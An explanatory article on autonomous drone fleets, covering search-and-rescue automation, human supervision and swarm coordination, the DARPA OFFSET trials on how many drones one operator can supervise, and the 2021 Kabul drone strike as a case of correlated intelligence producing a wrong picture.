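# Autonomous drone fleets in surveillance and tactical missions: safety, command and accountability

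## What a drone fleet does and how it is commanded

A drone fleet is a group of uncrewed aircraft that people manage together, whether or not the aircraft exchange information. Armies use fleets to find targets and sometimes to strike them. Police and border agencies use them to watch places and people, and fire services use them to search for missing people. Efforts to automate fleet control predate the current wave of AI. In the 2000s, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded a system that was meant to let soldiers request a view of a street or road while software chose the drones, flew them and aimed their cameras.

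*The Design Challenges of Drone Swarm Control* (Saffre, Hildmann and Karvonen, 2021) described the vast majority of drones as combining a remote pilot with a few simple automatic features, such as obstacle avoidance and return to base. In a fleet, having one pilot per aircraft gets expensive, and the pilots must also coordinate with each other. Software therefore steers the aircraft, while a human operator assigns tasks and monitors the fleet. Above the operator is the commander, who has authority over the mission, its limits and any use of force. In a small team, one person may do both jobs.

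An autonomous drone performs some functions, such as navigation or search, without step-by-step human control. Calling a drone "autonomous" is of little use without naming those functions.

### Four drones on a river

In a hypothetical example, a fire service sends four unarmed drones to search a few kilometres of wooded river for an overdue kayaker. Researchers have built or simulated each part of this scenario.

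It begins with tasking. The operator marks the stretch of river on a map, and software cuts it into sub-areas and shares them out. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration*, simulated a search of this sort and gave each sub-area a probability of holding at least one person. With no prior knowledge all sub-areas start equal, and the operator raises some of them as news comes in. Local knowledge enters here. Firefighters know that a river pins people against fallen trees and other obstructions, a point that Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer (2020), in *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions*, built into their account of DroneResponse, a river-search system that they were designing with emergency crews. (A UAV, or unmanned aerial vehicle, is a drone.)

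Newer systems accept orders in plain language. Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems*, describe a prototype with five components that run on large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots. One component splits the order into sub-tasks, another looks up places on the map, and another picks the drones and drafts their movements. The drones don't move until the operator has previewed and approved the plan. The preview is needed because the system may misread an order such as "check the near bank" and plan a flight to the wrong one. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) likewise turns a single natural-language instruction into a reconnaissance mission for several drones.

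After takeoff, each drone flies up and down its sub-area in parallel strips. Software holds altitude, keeps the drones apart and steers them around trees. The operator sets speed and altitude, perhaps lower and slower over dense woodland, and takes manual control only when a drone seems stuck.

To detect people, the software runs camera images through a neural network, a program that has learned from labelled pictures. The network draws a box around each possible person and attaches a confidence score. Good results on test pictures are weak evidence that a model will work in the field. Barr and colleagues cite field research in which models that matched the best benchmark results mistook tree limbs and rocks for people and missed real victims. High confidence scores can also be wrong. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), from the Stockholm International Peace Research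 Institute (SIPRI), describes an experiment in which vision software gave confidence scores above 99 per cent to images that no human could recognise. That experiment is about a decade old and vision models have improved since, but the score still shouldn't be read as the probability that a kayaker is in the water. An operator therefore looks at the picture and confirms or rejects the detection.

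If drones 2 and 3 each report a person, twelve metres apart, the software must work out whether they have seen one kayaker or two. Matching reports in this way is the first step in data fusion, which means combining reports from several sensors or sources into one estimate of what is happening. In the scheme of Agrawal and colleagues, the drones compare images and estimated coordinates, and a person may have to step in where satellite signals are weak, such as in a canyon. With a position error of fifteen metres, the twelve-metre gap would not show whether there were two people. *Remote Autonomy for Multiple Small Lowcost UAVs in GNSS-denied Search and Rescue* (2025) describes a working system in which a ground station merges what several consumer drones perceive into one 3D model of their surroundings, under one operator and without satellite navigation.

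Agreement between drones should raise confidence, but how much depends on whether they make their mistakes independently. Suppose a patch of river has a 1 per cent chance of holding the kayaker, and the detector fires on 80 per cent of real people and 5 per cent of empty patches (all made-up figures). One detection raises the chance to about 14 per cent. A second raises it to about 72 per cent if the drones' errors are independent. If both run the same model, and a pale rock that triggers one also triggers the other, the second detection adds nothing and the chance stays at about 14 per cent. The operator's map shows two confirmations in either case. In Kabul in 2021, several sources led to the same wrong conclusion, with far more serious consequences than a wasted search.

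Designers differ on how many drones should respond to a likely sighting. In a simulation in *UAVGENT* (2026), the supervising software sends every drone to encircle the spot after one detection. DroneResponse keeps the drone that made the sighting overhead, and the operator recalls the others after the commander has confirmed the find. Sending all four drones gives more angles on the victim, but if the detection was a log, no drone is searching the rest of the river for the kayaker. A cautious operator would hold drone 2 over the sighting, bring drone 3 round for a second view, and leave drones 1 and 4 on their strips until someone has checked the sighting.

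The last step is the report. Merritt and colleagues' prototype writes and stores a short summary after every command, so that a later order can refer to an earlier one. These summaries are useful, but they fall well short of an audit log, which records commands, sensor data, software versions and decisions so that a mission can be reconstructed. If a boat crew later finds the kayaker in a strip that drone 4 had marked as clear, investigators will want the images, the confidence threshold at the time and the name of whoever set it.

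### Flying, coordinating, perceiving, attacking

SIPRI divides autonomy into sensing, deciding and acting. According to the World Economic Forum's *Autonomous weapons are already here* (2017), SIPRI's survey found that autonomy supports very different capabilities in weapon systems, from mobility and targeting to monitoring the machine's own health. For a fleet, it helps to separate flight, coordination, perception and the choice of what to attack, because a machine can have one of these without the rest. The drones in a night-time light show keep formation but don't recognise objects. A landmine, SIPRI's example of the simplest kind of control rule, detonates when the weight on it falls between two set values, but it can't fly or exchange information with other mines. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) lists anti-radar missiles such as Israel's Harpy among autonomous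 weapons already in use. These missiles make the final selection of a target without being part of a fleet.

The river drones fly, coordinate and perceive by themselves, and they attack nothing. The distance to a weapon is shorter than that makes it sound. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in a definition that SIPRI quotes, treats selecting and attacking targets as the "critical functions" of a weapon, and under selecting it includes searching, detecting, identifying and tracking. The river software already does most of that. (The Pentagon draws its own line in Directive 3000.09.)

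### What happens if the person does nothing

People use "in the loop" and "on the loop" loosely, but the clearest difference is what the system does when the operator doesn't respond. With a human in the loop, the system cannot take a given action until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself unless the person watching it intervenes. Saffre and colleagues draw much the same distinction between management by consent and management by exception, in which the operator has only a veto.

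An autonomy label describes a particular action, never a whole drone. In DroneResponse, a drone at a high autonomy setting starts tracking a possible victim at once and broadcasts this to the other drones. At a low setting, it waits for a person to confirm the sighting. *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (2022), also about DroneResponse, describes a stricter arrangement in which the drone waits for a person to dispatch it and then requests input on specific tasks.

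Barr and colleagues use both arrangements in one detector. The drone stops and waits for the operator when its confidence score is above an upper threshold. When the score is between a lower threshold and the upper one, the drone scans around the object again and sends an alert that expires. If the operator is too busy to respond and the second scan doesn't raise the score, the software drops the sighting. It therefore treats a missed alert as if the operator had ruled out a person, and an overloaded operator can lose a victim without having made a decision.

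Saffre and colleagues cite research in which operators performed better under management by exception, where the drones act unless the operator objects. The value of that finding depends on the action. If the operator fails to object, a mistaken track wastes some battery, but a mistaken weapon release could kill someone. Requiring approval also has a weakness, since a person with too many alerts may click through them. Barr and colleagues cite earlier research in which even experienced operators had trouble with three drones in complex settings.

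### Who divides the work

A person or a machine has to decide which drone goes where, for example that drone 3 takes the east bank. *Commanding the Swarm* (Scharre, 2015) places the options on a scale from a central planner to coordination that arises as each drone reacts to its neighbours.

Under central control, one computer, often at the ground station, collects every drone's reports and assigns every task. It can reach a good plan quickly, but this arrangement needs a lot of radio capacity, and Scharre adds that detailed plans can break down when the situation changes fast. Centralised control is a single point of failure, according to an article in War on the Rocks, a defence website.

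With a lead drone, the operator steers one aircraft and the rest keep position around it. Keeping position is difficult even for two drones. Saffre and colleagues give the example of a pair hovering 100 metres apart that are told to close to 50. Each can accelerate at 10 metres per second squared, up to a speed of 10 metres per second. If they start to brake only at the 50-metre mark, each needs another 5 metres to stop, so they end up 40 metres apart. They then back away, overshoot again, and keep swinging between 40 and 60 metres, although nobody programmed them to. Halving the acceleration doubles the swing, to between 30 and 70 metres, because the drones take longer to brake. *Swarm Robotics* (2020), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, found no general method that explained how rules for individual robots produce the behaviour of a group.

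In decentralised coordination, the drones divide tasks among themselves without a single controller. One method is an auction, in which each drone calculates how far it would have to fly and how much battery it would use to cover an unassigned strip, then broadcasts the result as a bid. The drone with the lowest bid takes the strip. A fleet is a swarm if its drones use shared information to adjust to one another, rather than responding only to an operator's commands, so four drones flying four preset routes are a fleet but not a swarm.

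The differences come out when something breaks.

| | An ordinary drone fails | The controller or leader fails | The operator's link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central control | The controller gives its strip to another drone | Every drone loses its source of tasks at once | If the controller sits with the operator, the whole fleet loses it too; if it sits elsewhere, the last plan continues without correction |
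| Lead drone | The formation has a gap until the others close up | The followers have nothing to follow until software picks a new leader, an option that Agrawal and colleagues describe | The leader goes into its lost-link behaviour and may take the followers with it |
| Decentralised coordination | The others share out its strip, if they detect the loss | There is none to lose, but broken links between drones can split the fleet into groups that search one strip twice and another not at all | The drones go on dividing work under the last order |

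Jamming, radio interference that blocks control, video or satellite navigation signals, is a major military reason for decentralised coordination. Scharre notes that machines which coordinate by observing each other, as flocking birds do, have no direct link for a jammer to attack. However, a commander may not be able to predict what each drone will do. If the swarm is designed to keep working when jamming cuts off its operator, the operator also cannot stop it until the link is restored.

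### Command among people

Decentralised coordination is easy to confuse with decentralised command, partly because soldiers and engineers use "control" to mean different things. In the military definitions that UNIDIR collects, command and control are kinds of authority that people hold over forces and organisations. In robotics, a control architecture is the set of algorithms that distributes tasks within a swarm.

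Decentralised command means that subordinate people or units may decide how to carry out a commander's intent. On the river, the fire commander might tell two boat crews to search one bank each and let either crew call a drone over without asking, even if one central computer gave the drones every instruction. Conversely, a swarm's drones could divide their work by auction while the commander lets no subordinate decide anything.

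Scharre takes D-Day as a model for swarms that act on a commander's intent. A scattered airdrop wrecked the Allies' detailed plans, but it left small groups of paratroopers whom the Germans found nearly impossible to counter. Air University's *Designing for Doctrine* also applies decentralised execution to drone swarms, and cautions against relying too much on a constant flow of data between aircraft. The comparison with paratroopers works well as an argument about resilience but is much less useful on responsibility. A paratrooper could understand why a bridge mattered, refuse an unlawful order and answer afterwards for what he did, none of which a drone can do when it wins a strip at auction by comparing numbers.

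### When the link fails

Lost-link behaviour is what a drone is programmed to do when it loses contact with its operator. Somebody has to choose it before take-off, without knowing where the drone will be when contact is lost. Agrawal and colleagues describe two built-in manoeuvres, return to launch and landing in place, as responses to a low battery or a malfunction. Designers also use both for a lost link, along with holding position and continuing the mission under limits.

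When a drone loses its control link, returning home saves the aircraft but abandons whatever it was watching. If one jammer cuts off all four drones, they head for the same patch of ground at the same time. If the jamming also blocks satellite navigation, a drone may be unable to find its way home. Holding position keeps the camera on the swimmer and gives the link a chance to recover, but the battery drains and no one can move the drone out of a rescue helicopter's path. Landing at once clears the air, but the drone could come down on a road, a crowd, deep water or, in a war, enemy ground.

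A drone that loses its connection may save the mission by continuing under limits, such as flying only to the end of the strip and for no more than ten minutes. Wood and colleagues describe weapons that switch to autonomous operation to continue a mission when interference or electronic warfare cuts the connection. But the drone's orders may be out of date. The boat may already have the kayaker aboard, and an armed drone may be flying towards people who have since surrendered. In a swarm, a drone can also lose its leader or the other drones, and Wood and colleagues expect how armed drones behave when this happens to be a core concern.

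No setting is right for every moment of a mission. Agrawal and colleagues give an example from discussions with the US Navy about finding a sailor who has fallen overboard. If a drone had found the sailor and no other drone or rescue unit was near, the software would switch off its automatic return so that it would land in the water when its battery ran out and serve as a beacon. A person could still override this if the link was working.

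### The picture, the supervision, the responsibility

On the river, the worst outcome is missing a kayaker. The stakes are different when the same software is used with a weapon or in a police operation, but a commander faces the same three questions. The first is whether anyone can trust the fused picture, since two confirmations may come from the same mistake. The second is whether a person can supervise the fleet when alerts expire and a lack of response can count as approval. The third is who is accountable for the result if software drafted the plan, an operator approved it in a few seconds, a boat crew diverted one drone and an auction sent another to the wrong bank.

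## How many drones one person can supervise in the DARPA OFFSET trials

In October 2016, three F/A-18 fighter jets released 103 Perdix drones over China Lake, California. Each drone weighed 290 grams and could fly for about 20 minutes. The drones had no leader and adjusted to one another as their number changed. The test showed that a hundred cheap drones could survive a launch from a jet and stay coordinated. It did not settle how much of their activity one person could follow or correct.

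DARPA started OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) in 2017 to let small infantry units use up to 250 air and ground robots at once in a city. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) reports six field experiments of increasing difficulty. Northrop Grumman and Raytheon BBN each led a team that built a complete system. Before the last experiment, the defence publisher Janes reported that both would try to put more than 200 vehicles under one operator.

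The most detailed evidence comes from Raytheon's team. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) concluded that one person can. They were assessing their own team's system, but they published enough detail for readers to check the scope of that conclusion.

### Orders for groups

The missions took place in mock towns that the US Army uses for combat training. In a typical mission, the robots surveyed buildings to gather intelligence, looked for a high-value target, and then secured it. The fleet included small quadcopters and wheeled ground vehicles, all commercial models costing about $750 to $3,900.

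DARPA put up AprilTags, printed square markers that a camera can read easily, so the robots didn't have to recognise real people or weapons. Each tag stood for something, such as a building entrance, a civilian, a hostile fighter or a bomb. Some tags came with a Bluetooth device that could "neutralise" a robot, which then had to abandon its task until a "medic" revived it.

The swarm commander, the person in charge of the robots, wore a virtual-reality headset and stood over a three-dimensional model of the town, similar to the sand tables officers use to plan battles. The commander could point at a vehicle to see its battery level, equipment and current task. Sounds signaled important events, such as the loss of a vehicle.

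The commander gave most orders to groups of vehicles. The commander chose a "tactic", such as surveying a building, and a central program called the dispatcher picked nearby vehicles with the right cameras. Each vehicle then planned its own route. The commander could also choose the vehicles individually, but this took longer. Before the mission, the team wrote a plan that combined many tactics so the commander could start a whole phase with one signal. Oregon State University, where Adams works, quoted her comparing the commander to a quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments to it.

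The swarm commander was mainly an operator, despite the title. Another team member often decided which tactics to issue and passed them on by voice. A second OFFSET team split the roles more clearly. In *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), the commander sets objectives and changes the plan, while a separate swarm operator directly commands the swarm.

The figure of one person includes only the person giving orders to the vehicles, and leaves out many people on the ground. Raytheon's team also had safety spotters in the field, people who changed drone batteries, and someone who walked through the launch area with a Bluetooth device to revive neutralised drones.

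### Workload at Fort Campbell

The final experiment took place in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, an army base on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee. Adams and colleagues collected workload data during twelve shifts, eight in the mock town and four in a hotel conference room, where the team used only simulated vehicles because of rain. The study had two participants, who had both helped develop the system since 2017 and used its interface several hours a week.

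The commanders wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded their speech. A meter on the table measured noise. Every five seconds, an algorithm turned these readings into a workload score between 0 and 100. The researchers counted scores of 60 or more as overload and 25 or less as underload. About every ten minutes, an experimenter also asked the commanders to rate their workload, stress and fatigue from 1 to 7.

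Of 12,181 usable scores, 377 (3.1 per cent) were in the overload range and none were in the underload range. (Adams and colleagues give 3.2 per cent for overload, which is the ratio of overload scores to normal ones.) On these figures, one trained person can run such a mission and most of the time will not be overwhelmed.

That average covers very different conditions, including periods when the radio network had failed and the vehicles were sitting on the ground. On 16 November the team was performing for visitors and tried to keep as many vehicles moving as possible. In the first 35 minutes, 16 per cent of the commander's workload scores were in the overload range, against about 5 per cent for the rest of the shift. Dozens of vehicles had taken off together and got in one another's way. The commander would normally have let them resolve the conflicts on their own, but with visitors watching,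 stepped in early and issued many extra orders. Workload peaked when the commander was trying to work out which vehicles were stuck, and whether those coming back had finished their tasks or been put out of action.

The number of vehicles alone would not have predicted two episodes the next day. In the first, the commander was overloaded for four minutes and fifteen seconds, the longest unbroken overload of the study, while handling only 30 simulated vehicles. Communications kept failing and orders didn't go through. Later in that shift, quadcopters began falling just after launch in gusts of up to 28 miles per hour. The commander's display was receiving no position data, so for several minutes the commander couldn't call the other quadcopters back.

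The interviews afterwards support this. One commander felt "red lined" when picking each vehicle by hand because automatic allocation was unreliable. In one case the commander had to launch only simulated drones from a list that also contained real ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. In another, the commander recalled "flying blind" when the positions on the display were at least half a minute old.

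The workload scores are rough. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers did not measure visual workload and instead used an average from a model of a different task, although one of the two commanders rated vision as the largest part of the job. The noise meter failed in every shift. The algorithm that calculated the scores was trained on data from people supervising a single simulated aircraft, and it sometimes overestimated physical effort because stress also raises heart rate and breathing rate. The self-ratings were mostly lower than the calculated scores, but the experimenter missed the one scheduled rating that would have coincided with a period of high workload on 17 November.

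### Launched, tasked, examined

"A swarm of 100" can mean 100 vehicles on the launch pad, 100 that flew at some point in a two-hour shift, or 100 carrying out orders at once. These counts differed considerably at Fort Campbell.

| Period in November 2021 | Vehicles available | Vehicles deployed | Swarm commanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16th, first 35 minutes | 91 physical | 74, many of them more than once | One |
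| 16th, after the visitors left | 91 physical, 30 simulated | 103 different vehicles | One |
| 17th, a simulated run | 125 simulated | More than 100 at once | One |
| 18th, afternoon | 140 physical, 50 simulated | 110 different vehicles | Two |

The number of physical vehicles still active on the 16th fell steeply within minutes as the mock enemy neutralised them. The clearest case of one person tasking more than 100 vehicles at once is therefore the simulated run on the 17th. But simulated vehicles always carried out their orders and never blocked one another, which spared the commander much of the work that had caused trouble the day before.

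C4ISRNET's *Contractors demonstrate single-user drone swarm at DARPA experiment* reported a higher figure, saying that one operator of Raytheon's system had controlled 130 physical and 30 simulated drones. No shift with workload data matches that description. The only one with more than 130 physical vehicles had two commanders, who divided the town between them. The figure may come from one of the eight other shifts that Raytheon's team worked at Fort Campbell, but the team collected no workload data during those.

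A person examined far fewer decisions still. The plan that opened the shift on the 16th contained eight tactics, each sending out several vehicles, so the commander checked eight orders and left dozens of flight paths to the software. The commander also did not have to judge whether a figure in a doorway was a fighter or a resident, because reading a tag settled that and triggered the vehicle's response. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system that had to recognise real objects would make more errors and might raise the workload. The team had tried live video in earlier experiments, but poor pictures and limited radio capacity meant it was not much use outdoors.

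The trials are good evidence that an expert can direct a large fleet through group orders, but weak evidence that the same person could check whether the fleet has correctly identified what it detects, which is the task that matters when the drones are armed.

### The fan-out estimate

In robotics, fan-out is the number of robots that one person can supervise at an acceptable level of performance. In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) looked for measurements to help predict how many robots a team should have and how autonomous they should be. A common estimate of fan-out needs only two measurements. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it going again.

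Suppose that a drone can work alone for 120 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention. Once the operator has finished with the first drone, there are 120 seconds until it needs help again, which is enough time for eight others. Adding the first one back gives nine:

robots per person = neglect time / interaction time + 1 = 120 / 15 + 1 = 9

After 135 seconds the operator is back at the first drone and hasn't had a spare second on the way round.

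It is hard for one person to supervise 100 drones by attending to them one at a time. If each interaction took 15 seconds, each drone would have to operate unattended for 99 × 15 = 1,485 seconds, or nearly 25 minutes, but the OFFSET drones' batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes. If the neglect time, which is how long a drone can operate unattended, were 120 seconds, the operator would have to deal with each drone in about 1.2 seconds.

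Group orders get around this limit. If one 15-second order keeps ten vehicles busy for two minutes, the formula gives nine groups, or 90 vehicles. This is roughly how Raytheon's team could put so many robots under one person. It also explains why the commanders so disliked picking vehicles by hand, because every vehicle that needs its own order counts as a whole group in the calculation.

Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, caution that fan-out varies with the task, the interface and the swarm's behaviour. The formula also assumes that drones need help one at a time, at regular intervals, but real alerts arrive at random, and some come while the operator is still busy with the previous one.

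### Why an average of 83 per cent is too busy

Suppose 100 drones each raise one alert every 20 minutes on average, and an operator needs an average of 10 seconds per alert. These figures are invented and generous. Together the drones raise an average of one alert every 12 seconds, so the operator is busy 83 per cent of the time, which seems to leave a comfortable margin.

The simplest model of a waiting line, which mathematicians call M/M/1, shows how much of the margin is real. In this model the average time that an alert waits before the operator gets to it is

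average wait = handling time × busy share / (1 − busy share)

With 100 drones, the wait is 10 × 0.833 / 0.167, or 50 seconds. The denominator is the share of the operator's time that is free, and the wait rises steeply as that share approaches zero.

| Drones | Operator busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 42% | 7 seconds |
| 80 | 67% | 20 seconds |
| 100 | 83% | 50 seconds |
| 115 | 96% | 230 seconds |
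| 120 | 100% | Grows for as long as the mission lasts |

Going from 100 to 115 drones produces 15 per cent more alerts but makes the wait more than four times as long. The fan-out formula does not reflect this longer wait, and would allow 121 drones with 1,200 seconds of neglect time and 10 seconds of interaction time.

The 50 seconds is an average. In the same model, about 31 per cent of alerts wait more than a minute, and 11 per cent more than two. Letting unanswered alerts expire, as Barr and colleagues' detector does, would shorten the queue but lose some sightings.

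In the model, alerts arrive independently and at a steady average rate, and many take a short time to handle while a few take a long time. One operator handles them in order of arrival, never tires and does nothing else. Some of these assumptions make the result too pessimistic. If every alert took exactly 10 seconds, the average wait would be half as long, or 25 seconds with 100 drones and 115 seconds with 115 drones. A good interface would also move urgent alerts to the front of the queue.

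The other assumptions are mostly optimistic. If planning and conversation take a quarter of an operator's time on top of the 83 per cent, the total exceeds 100 per cent. Both OFFSET commanders said that talking to teammates added to their workload.

The most doubtful assumption is that alerts arrive independently. A jammer, a gust of wind or a software fault affects many drones at once. If 20 drones raise an alert simultaneously, and the operator has nothing else to do, the last alert still waits 190 seconds and the average one 95. At Fort Campbell, blocked vehicles came in clusters after each mass launch, as did the falling quadcopters in a cluster of their own. Clustered alerts also most need a quick response, because they often share a cause that is still doing damage.

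The model also assumes that operators do not change from moment to moment, and Hunt and colleagues found signs that they do. They showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished during each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload. After a small drop in the number of drones, people tended to report a higher workload than the new number would normally produce, as though the harder clip were still affecting them. After a small rise, they tended to report the same workload or less. This pattern disappeared when the number changed by eight or more, but sudden increases of that size made people less accurate. The effects were modest, and spotting a missing dot is very different from running a mission. Still, the number of active vehicles at Fort Campbell changed by dozens within minutes, which steady-state calculations do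 not take into account.

### Eight British drones and ninety-six Chinese ones

Since OFFSET ended, people have continued to make claims about large fleets, usually giving only the number of aircraft. To interpret these claims, readers also need to know how many of those aircraft had tasks at the same time and how many decisions a person looked at before the machines acted.

The British Army's trials are small by that measure. In September 2026 Dstl, the UK defence ministry's science laboratory, described eight weeks of Army experiments with a swarm of eight uncrewed aircraft, which followed flight demonstrations of two rival industry systems. Soldiers now operate the test system themselves, and more field trials are planned for 2026 and 2027. The system's intended uses include reconnaissance and surveillance. With eight drones and the alert rate used above, an operator would be busy about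 7 per cent of the time and could look carefully at every alert. An army can learn a lot from trials of this size about where a swarm is useful and how soldiers handle it, but not what happens when an operator is busy 80 per cent of the time. Dstl did not report how many operators were involved, how hard they worked or which actions needed their approval.

A company claim from the same year involves far more aircraft. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, describe control software from the American firm MSBAI that coordinates simulated teams of 200 aircraft. Like OFFSET's simulated run, this is evidence about the software's capacity. Measuring an operator's capacity would require a separate test with people.

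The claims about China's Atlas system are the hardest of these to judge, because everything known about it comes from Chinese state media and experts with ties to the state, and nobody has verified it independently. SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* summarises footage from the state broadcaster CCTV, which said that one person was controlling the whole fleet. Each launch vehicle reportedly carries 48 fixed-wing drones, and one command vehicle can reportedly manage up to 96. In the footage, the system reportedly picked out a command vehicle from three similar-looking targets and sent drones to hit it.

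Even if CCTV's report is accurate, 96 is the number of drones the vehicle can manage, not the number one person can supervise. The demonstration had three targets, and CCTV says the software chose among them by itself. The person may have approved that choice, only watched it or done neither. If an army wanted one person to check each attack, and all 96 drones reached their targets together, the last drone would wait almost 16 minutes at ten seconds per picture. Commanders who wanted all the drones to strike at once would have to approve the attack in bulk beforehand or leave the final choice to the machines.

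In ordinary practice, one person supervises far fewer drones than any of these figures. US civil rules normally limit a pilot to one drone at a time. *Drone-Megaddon 2026* (Krishnan and Ting, 2026), a proposal for steering several drones by spoken instructions, reports that in war, small units that fly for long periods typically give each drone its own operator, because flying and watching several at once is too much work. Jamming adds to the work because it often forces the operator back to steering by camera or flying by hand. A drone that needs constant steering has a neglect time close to zero, so the fan-out formula gives one drone per person.

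## How several sources produced one wrong picture in Kabul in 2021

On 29 August 2021, a missile from an American drone killed ten civilians, seven of them children, in a courtyard in Kabul. Unlike the OFFSET commanders, who had too many vehicles to look closely at any of them, the team behind the strike followed one car for about eight hours. It also compared the video with intelligence from several other sources, but still mistook an aid worker for a bomber.

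People piloted the drones and interpreted the video, and a person approved the strike, so this was not an AI failure. The team's performance is a baseline for human review, and software meant to help people judge a fused picture has to do better.

### Eight hours behind a white Corolla

Three days before the strike, a suicide bomber from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, had killed 13 American service members and more than 100 civilians at Kabul airport, where US troops were running an evacuation. U.S. Central Command (2021), the headquarters in charge, gave the most detailed official timeline of what followed at a press briefing on 17 September. Its commander, General Frank McKenzie, said that in the 36 hours before the strike his officers received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent attacks. Most came from intercepted signals and some from human sources. Some reports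 supported one another and others conflicted.

A white Toyota Corolla came up repeatedly in intelligence reports. Other intelligence tied a compound in the city to ISIS-K planners. On the morning of August 29, crews were watching the compound with as many as six MQ-9 Reapers, which are large, remotely flown armed drones.

A white Corolla pulled up there at 8:52. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, a 43-year-old engineer at the American aid group Nutrition and Education International, according to newspaper investigations described in NPR's *U.S. Drone Strike Targeted Aid Worker Carrying Water, Not Explosives* (2021). The strike cell, a team in Qatar, followed him for the rest of his working day. McKenzie's briefing and Air & Space Forces Magazine describe how the cell interpreted his movements. The innocent explanations for them come largely from Schmitt and Mazzetti (2021) and their colleagues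 at The New York Times.

| Local time | On the video | What the strike cell made of it | What Ahmadi was doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:52 am | A man at the compound hands over a bag | Contact with ISIS-K. The airport bomber had also used a computer bag | Picking up a co-worker's computer on the way to the office |
| 11:19 am | Three men unload bags and jugs at another compound | At about this time, intelligence came in that an ISIS-K cell leader was dropping off supplies | Working. The compound held the aid group's office |
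| 2:00 to 3:47 pm | Men load the boot of the car | Explosives | Loading canisters of water for his family |
| 4:51 pm | The car backs into a courtyard about 3 km from the airport, and a man walks up to it | A car bomb within moments of its target, and an accomplice | Arriving home |

The commander of the strike cell had the authority to fire. At 4:53 a single Hellfire missile hit the car, its fuse set to detonate inside the vehicle to limit harm to anyone nearby. The cell believed only two adult men were present. CIVIC (2021), an organisation that works to protect civilians in war, published the names of the dead, who included Ahmadi, three of his children and a two-year-old called Hayat.

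The flames were much bigger than a Hellfire should cause. The cell took them for a second explosion, which seemed to confirm that the car had been full of explosives. Analysts later decided that a propane tank behind the car had most likely caught fire.

### Nineteen days to an apology

Central Command announced on the day of the strike that it was confident it had hit its target, but people inside the operation had reason to doubt this almost at once. Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours* describes 66 partly redacted pages of the first military investigation, which Central Command released after a request from The New York Times. Six of nine witnesses had learned soon after the strike that civilians might be among the dead, one about 20 minutes after the missile hit. Within three hours, analysts believed that three children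 had died. On 1 September, General Mark Milley, the most senior US military officer, nevertheless called it a "righteous strike".

Reporters then collected evidence the strike cell never had. They spoke to Ahmadi's relatives, examined security camera footage and looked at the courtyard. According to VOA, the Times found one dent in a nearby gate and no blown-out walls, which made a second explosion unlikely. On 17 September McKenzie called the strike a mistake, apologised, and said the dead were unlikely to have been connected with ISIS-K.

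Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a second review from the Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said. In 45 days Said interviewed 29 people, 22 of whom took part directly in the operation. He found no violation of the law of war and no criminal negligence by any individual. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) quotes his finding of an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people.

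Said thought that the intelligence itself had probably been sound and that the mistake was deciding that it referred to "that house and that car", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. This is hard to reconcile with McKenzie's account in September, when he insisted that the compound was an ISIS-K site and said that rockets had come from it the next day. Outsiders can't settle the matter because the full report is secret. The Intercept (2021) pointed out that the public got a one-page summary without the specific intelligence.

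McKenzie and General Richard Clarke of Special Operations Command considered whether anyone should be disciplined for the strike. Neither recommended any punishment, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *No Accountability for Kabul Airstrike That Killed 10 Civilians, Pentagon Says*, and on 13 December the Pentagon announced that Austin had accepted their advice. McKenzie had himself told reporters in September that he was "fully responsible" for the strike.

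### When two reports count as one

In the river search, two drones running the same model could both mistake one pale rock for a person. The same arithmetic explains much of what can go wrong with intelligence. The figures below are invented, and nobody has published the strike cell's estimates.

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a given car is carrying a bomb. Two reports then come in, and each is 20 times likelier if the suspicion is true than if it is false. That 20 is the report's likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule says how to use it:

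odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The odds start at 1 to 99. The first report, with a likelihood ratio of 20, raises them to 20 to 99, or a probability of about 17 per cent. If the second report has the same ratio and is independent of the first, it raises the odds to 400 to 99, or about 80 per cent. If it merely repeats the first, its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at about 17 per cent.

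Suppose ten of 1,000 cars carry bombs, and one kind of report flags 80 per cent of the bombers and 4 per cent of the other drivers. The first report puts 8 bombers and about 40 innocent drivers under suspicion. A second, independent report of the same kind narrows this to six or seven bombers and one or two innocent drivers. If the second report only repeats the first, all 40 innocent drivers remain under suspicion, with two reports against each of them.

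Reports can repeat one another without anyone noticing. Two intercepts may record the same rumour, or two analysts may write up the same intercept, and the public record does not show how many of McKenzie's 60 reports had separate origins. Extra drones have the same limitation, since six cameras can confirm that men are putting heavy containers into a car without showing what is inside them.

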